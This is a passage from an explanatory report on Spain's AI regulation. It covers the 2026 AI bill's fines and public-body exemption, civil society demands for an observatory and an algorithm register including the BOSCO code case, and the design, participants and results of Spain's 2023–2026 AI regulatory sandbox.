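The bill would have allowed fines of up to €35 million or 7% of a company's turnover for the worst offences, and up to €500,000 or 0.5% for minor ones. The draft that the AEPD examined would have halved the fine for a company that admitted responsibility and paid early. The ministry defended such reductions as a way to put correction before punishment, and said that the bill took account of the size of small firms.

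Under the draft, people who complained would have had to treat their complaint as rejected if the authority did not respond within three months. The AEPD warned that this could leave them without a decision on the substance of their complaint and might violate the constitutional right to effective judicial protection. It also thought many people would not know which authority to approach, and recommended a single point of entry.

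The bill could exempt public bodies from fines because the AI Act lets each country decide how far to fine its own authorities. The exemption was still a retreat from early 2023, when Ruiz de Toledo had spoken of fining administrations as well as companies. The AEPD wanted a closed list of AI offences that would count as serious or very serious misconduct by individual officials, because the draft referred to disciplinary rules only in general terms and didn't specify which offences qualified.

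The groups saw this exemption as a central weakness. In their 2022 letter they had asked AESIA to concentrate on public as well as private users of algorithms, and a ministry that wrongly refuses someone a benefit may do as much harm as a company. The exemption has a rationale, since a fine on a ministry mostly moves public money around. But without fines, enforcement relies more on publicity and discipline, and both depend on outsiders being able to find out what went wrong.

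### The observatory and the ideas laboratory

In its 2020 AI strategy, the government promised an observatory of the social impact of algorithms, OBISAL. AlgorithmWatch reported that more than two years later nothing was known about it. The groups say that SEDIA promised IA Ciudadana in September 2022, and again in May 2023, to set up the observatory under AESIA and give civil society a direct and formal role in it. This is consistent with what participants said about Artigas, since she could have refused them a role in designing the agency and still offered them one in the observatory.

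The 2023 statute gave AESIA a department to follow trends and assess the social impact of AI, but that is not the same as an observatory in which the groups take part. It is unclear whether OBISAL ever opened under its own name. SEDIA does not appear to have explained what happened to the promise.

AESIA's 2024 action plan made a partly overlapping proposal for a "laboratory of ideas and action" to encourage a national debate on the limits of AI. The laboratory would publish reports, including on questions that citizens raised through civil society, and hold regular discussions with associations and foundations that defend people against bias and rights violations. It would also advise judges on AI disputes when courts asked for help. The laboratory's department would start with three people.

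This is the closest AESIA has come to what the groups wanted, and it gives them a way to put topics on the agenda. But the plan's description of the laboratory does not reserve seats for them or require AESIA to act on what they say. The same department would also run publicity campaigns to build trust in AI, which could be hard to reconcile with criticism of it.

When AESIA (2025) announced Gago's appointment, it described a new phase in which it would give citizens security and confidence in the use of AI. In September 2026 Gago denied that AI was out of control and called for "more transparency and responsibility", according to Europa Press' *El director de la Aesia rechaza que la IA esté "desbocada"* (2026). Código Cero's *A AESIA alíase coas empresas para converter a IA nun motor* (2026) reported that a month later he reaffirmed AESIA's commitment to helping companies adopt AI and argued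 that regulation should become a competitive advantage. In these statements, neither AESIA nor Gago addressed who controls the agency or what part the groups should have in it.

### The register of algorithms and the BOSCO case

The groups also wanted a public register of the algorithms that the state uses, because people cannot scrutinise a system they don't know exists. The government would describe how each system was designed, publish its test cases and make its source code available for outside review. For systems that learn from data, it would describe the training process and the data instead. The register would cover simple rule-based programs as well as AI.

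Their reason was the refusals they reported after asking about more than a dozen automated systems. The grounds ranged from intellectual property to national security, and each refusal meant a complaint to the transparency council and then, often, a court case. They also found the government inconsistent, because SEDIA had published the code of Radar COVID, its contact-tracing app, while other ministries treated any access to code as a security risk.

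The 2026 bill met part of the demand. It would have created an inventory of all AI systems used in administrative procedures, not only high-risk ones. It would also have created an AI delegate to coordinate compliance and advise on purchases. The ministry said it had added these measures, which the AI Act does not require, in response to many submissions in the public consultation. The minister, Óscar López, presented the bill as proof that regulation and innovation do not compete.

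The inventory was narrower than the register. It covered central government but not the regions or town councils, which run many of the services people use. A later decree would have settled the details, and the ministry did not promise in its announcement to publish the entries or any code. The AEPD noted that the draft did not name the body that would compile the inventory. A list limited to AI might also have left out programs that apply fixed rules, however much they affect people.

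BOSCO, the electricity discount program, applies fixed rules of this kind. Civio asked for its source code after finding that it turned down some people who were entitled to the discount. Another ministry refused, and two lower courts sided with the government. According to the groups, SEDIA publicly supported Civio's position.

In September 2025 the Supreme Court ordered the government to give Civio access to the code. The judges held that people have a right to know how the state's software makes decisions about them, and that intellectual property and security concerns did not justify keeping the code secret in this case. The ruling strengthens later requests for code, but it does not oblige the government to list its systems, so people must find out that a program exists before they can request its code.

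## Who could take part in the sandbox, and what could be tested there?

In Spain's sandbox, companies volunteered to meet rules that were not yet in force, and SEDIA used their experience to improve guides for everyone else. Most regulatory sandboxes instead let companies try out a product without meeting every rule. The competition authority, the CNMC, pointed out this difference in its July 2023 *Informe sobre el proyecto de Real Decreto que establece un entorno controlado*. Because the guides were the sandbox's main output, critics cared about who would shape them as well as which systems companies would test.

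### From application to self-assessment

The Ministerio de Asuntos Económicos y Transformación Digital's *Real Decreto 817/2023* (2023) allowed a company or public body to apply with a high-risk system, a general-purpose system or a foundation model (a large model that others can adapt to many tasks). The applicant had to be based in Spain or have a lead partner that was, and its system had to be ready for use or sale by the end of the programme. An organisation that only used a system could join with the provider. Participants were not paid. A consumer association or migrants' group that neither made nor used such a system could not apply.

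The decree excluded military and national security systems. It also excluded most of what EU governments wanted to ban: subliminal manipulation, exploiting people's vulnerabilities, social scoring, and live biometric identification by police outside certain exceptions.

SEDIA's AI department assessed the applications. It looked at how innovative, explainable and mature each system was, its social or business impact, and its fit with the government's Charter of Digital Rights. It also sought a mix of risk types and counted being a small firm or startup in an applicant's favour. The secretary of state made the final choice. The CNMC had found the draft criteria too discretionary and noted that they had no weights. The final decree left the weights to each call for applications.

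Each participant then agreed a plan with SEDIA for meeting the draft Act's requirements on risk management, data quality, documentation, automatic logs, transparency, human oversight, accuracy and security. For example, the provider of a tool that ranks job applicants would have to check its training data, record how the tool behaves and make sure a person can supervise it.

When the work was done, the provider assessed its own system and sent the documents to SEDIA. If they were satisfactory, the provider presented its assessment in person. If not, it had three months to fix the problems or leave. SEDIA could ask for specific tests, but a pass had no legal effect outside the sandbox. Providers also had to plan how they would monitor their systems in use.

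SEDIA appointed a group of unpaid experts from universities, professional bodies, other associations or business. They helped participants comply, contributed to the guides and had to keep information confidential. At least one had to have a background in both AI and another field, such as gender, ethics or law. Only public authorities could be observers, and their task was to give opinions and warn of possible breaches of the law.

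At the end, SEDIA had to publish a report with conclusions and recommendations. It could release the technical guides whenever it saw fit, and they stayed confidential until then.

### What CECU asked for and what changed

CECU (2023), the consumer federation in IA Ciudadana, commented on a draft of the decree in May 2023. It welcomed the sandbox and the inclusion of public bodies, but complained that the consultation was too short. The government had cited urgency, although it had announced the project almost a year earlier. The decree does not seem urgent in hindsight, because the call for participants opened 19 months after CECU sent its comments.

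CECU's main objection was that the draft took most of its rules from the Council's version of the AI Act. Two committees of the European Parliament had just voted for stronger protections, including bans on crime prediction, police emotion detection and biometric identification in public spaces. The draft listed the first two as high-risk uses, so companies could apparently test them. Retrospective identification by the police and any remote identification by private companies also seemed eligible. CECU feared that Spain would help companies develop systems that the EU might prohibit a few months later.

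The table compares the draft, as CECU described it, with the decree that the cabinet approved in November.

| Issue | May 2023 draft | Final decree | Did CECU get what it wanted? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model for the rules | Mostly the Council's text | The Council's text, with updates to the technical documents if the negotiations changed it | Partly |
| Fundamental rights impact assessment | Not required | Not required, but participants must report on gender impact | No |
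| Public information stage before selection | None | None | No |
| Data quality criteria | Set by the authority, with no role for civil society | Same | No |
| Crime prediction and police emotion detection | Listed as high-risk | Same | No |
| Live biometric identification by police | Excluded, with exceptions | Same | No |
| Insurance | Missing from the high-risk list | Life and health insurance added, with an exception for small firms' own use | Mostly |
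| Expert group | Helps participants comply | Also helps improve the guides | Partly |
| Monitoring committee | Public authorities only | No committee | No |
| Serious incidents | Participants must report them; consequences unclear | SEDIA can end a system's participation | Partly |
| Release of the guides | When the authority decides | Same | No |

CECU had asked for civil society and affected groups to have seats on the monitoring committee, but the final decree dropped the committee and instead allowed other authorities to cooperate with SEDIA. CECU also wanted to make it easier for people harmed by a test to get compensation, either by requiring the participant to prove it was not at fault or by holding it liable regardless of fault. The decree kept the ordinary rule, under which participants are liable only for a breach, negligence or intent.

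The draft counted a system in a listed area as high-risk only if its output was relevant to a decision and could therefore create a significant risk. CECU wanted to remove this condition, but the decree kept it and extended it to cover risks to workers' rights.

The choice of the Council's text mattered less in the end, because the AI Act was final when SEDIA opened the call in December 2024, and participants prepared for the Act itself. A late change to the decree made this possible by keeping it in force until the Act applied in Spain, or for 36 months at most. The CNMC had warned that the July draft would expire when the Act entered into force, and that projects might end abruptly. The Act entered into force in August 2024, before the call opened.

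The complaint about the missing impact assessment is stronger. Spain could have used the sandbox to work out how to do a useful assessment, years before the final Act makes one compulsory for some users.

### Why did the government start with companies?

The government opened pre-registration on 2 October 2023, before the decree existed. The Ministerio de Asuntos Económicos y Transformación Digital's *Open the pre-registration process for the participation of entities and experts* (2023) said that the sandbox would bring authorities closer to AI companies so that they could define good practice. The decree's preamble adds that guides based on evidence and experiments would make the rules easier to follow, especially for small and medium-sized firms, and could contribute to European guidelines and technical standards.

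There is a good case for including companies. The Act requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, for instance, and a company that has tried to meet this requirement for a medical device knows things that officials and campaigners don't. The participants also took on extra work and weren't exempted from any rules. But this doesn't justify leaving out the people whom their systems affect. A recruitment firm can explain what it costs to test a ranking tool for bias, but rejected applicants may be better able to explain the tool's mistakes.

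The CNMC also saw a risk that participants could gain an unfair advantage by deliberately skewing the guides in their own favour, so it thought that only public authorities should write and supervise them. According to the CNMC's summary of the impact report, the government argued that the sandbox would not significantly affect competition because everyone would have access to the resulting knowledge. Shared access addresses the concern about private information better than the concern about biased guides.

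There is no known direct reply to CECU. The decree's preamble notes that the government published the draft for consultation and obtained reports from the interior and justice ministries, the AEPD and the CNMC, among others. It cites the need to start the sandbox quickly as the reason for the decree's immediate entry into force. An annex explains that the decree reproduces the Council's list of high-risk systems for transparency and legal certainty, but doesn't explain why the list includes uses that Parliament wanted to ban. The decree also records that the government acted in agreement with the Council of State, its top legal advisory body, but doesn't give that body's reasoning.

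### Who took part?

SEDIA received 44 applications and provisionally selected 12 systems in April 2025, according to the Ministerio para la Transformación Digital y de la Función Pública's *El Gobierno pone en marcha el primer entorno de pruebas* (2025).

| Area | Systems |
|---|---|
| Essential services | Credit scoring from bank transactions; processing of transcribed emergency calls |
| Biometrics | Age checks at vending machines; facial recognition in crowds |
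| Employment | Ranking of applicants on the job site InfoJobs; matching of freelancers with projects |
| Critical infrastructure | Monitoring of transport sites; cybersecurity for electricity networks |
| Machinery | An assistant for Airbus operators, based on Google's Gemini |
| Medical devices and diagnostics | Sleep treatment; phone calls to monitor patients; prediction of metabolic disease |

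None of the 12 systems was for policing, migration, courts or education. CECU had feared that Spain would test crime prediction or emotion detection by police, which the decree did not rule out, but this did not happen.

Its concern about biometric identification was better founded. The ministry described BioSurveillance, made by Herta Security, as video surveillance designed to identify several people at once in crowded places. It did not say whether the police or private clients would use it. Herta still had to comply with data protection law while in the sandbox, and the Act's ban on live identification by the police already applied. Even so, public officials were helping a company prepare the kind of product that IA Ciudadana wanted to ban in public spaces.

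No ministry, regional government or town council was among the providers. The closest was a Galician research foundation whose system processes calls to the region's 112 emergency centre. The July 2023 draft would have given public bodies extra credit in the selection, but the CNMC objected that this favoured them over private competitors, and the final decree dropped this provision. Its omission made the sandbox less likely to examine the state's own algorithms, which were a priority for the Spanish groups.

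The size of the participating companies is harder to establish. The ministry expected up to 18 small or medium-sized firms and 6 startups at the first meeting, a total of twice the number of systems selected. A year later it gave the same figures for the companies behind the 44 applications. Small technology firms seem to have had most of the places, but Airbus and Adevinta, which runs InfoJobs, also took part.

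No organisation representing consumers, workers or patients was among the 12 providers. Their members could most likely have taken part through the expert group. SEDIA appointed the group on 8 June 2025 through the Ministerio para la Transformación Digital y de la Función Pública's *Resolución de la Secretaria de Estado de Digitalización e Inteligencia Artificial* (2025), about two months after the programme was due to start. In its press releases, the ministry thanks the experts but does not name them. Any who came from civil society served as individuals and had no power to decide which systems took part or passed.

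### The results and the guides

Eleven of the 12 systems finished, according to the Ministerio para la Transformación Digital y de la Función Pública's *El Gobierno concluye con éxito el primer Sandbox de inteligencia artificial* (2026). The ministry did not identify the twelfth or explain why it did not finish. In another version of the press release, the ministry put the cost at about €4.3 million, paid from Spain's post-pandemic recovery plan. That is almost €400,000 for each system that finished, though the guides were meant to benefit many more companies.

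The two versions also describe the last phase differently, one as verifying compliance with the AI Act and the other as supporting compliance. "Supporting" is closer to the decree, since the companies assessed themselves and the result had no legal value elsewhere.

Deloitte and OdiseIA had drafted the first guides before any company tested them. This is hard to reconcile with the CNMC's advice that only public authorities should write the guides, but the final decree explicitly allowed third parties to help prepare them. OdiseIA had signed the 2022 letter about AESIA, so at least one of the groups had some influence. But it worked as a government contractor, and the other signatories had not chosen it to speak for them. Its involvement did not give them the formal role they had requested.

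The finished guides are on AESIA's website, and the ministry presents them as practical help with the high-risk requirements until technical standards are ready. Several of those requirements, including human oversight and checks on data, protect people's rights. But the ministry's announcement mentions neither guidance on fundamental rights impact assessments nor the report of conclusions that the decree required SEDIA to publish.

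### The next sandbox

The 2026 AI bill would have let any market surveillance or notifying authority open a sandbox in its own field. According to the ministry's summary, the public authorities responsible for policy in that field and for the fundamental rights concerned would have had to take part. This was an improvement on 2023, when SEDIA could choose whether to invite other authorities. The summary mentions no role for civil society or affected groups.

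AESIA planned to open new calls under the bill, but the bill lapsed, and the 2023 decree had also expired by November 2026. AESIA still has money set aside for a sandbox, but Spanish law no longer sets out how to choose participants or whom to consult.

Spain will still need a sandbox, because its programme ended in June 2026 and the AI Act requires every member state to have at least one in operation by August 2027, alone or jointly with other states. The deadline was originally 2 August 2026, but the 2026 amendments postponed it. The Act lets national authorities involve others who work in or on AI, but it does not guarantee civil society a part. The next Spanish government could therefore give the groups a formal role in the new sandbox without changing EU law.
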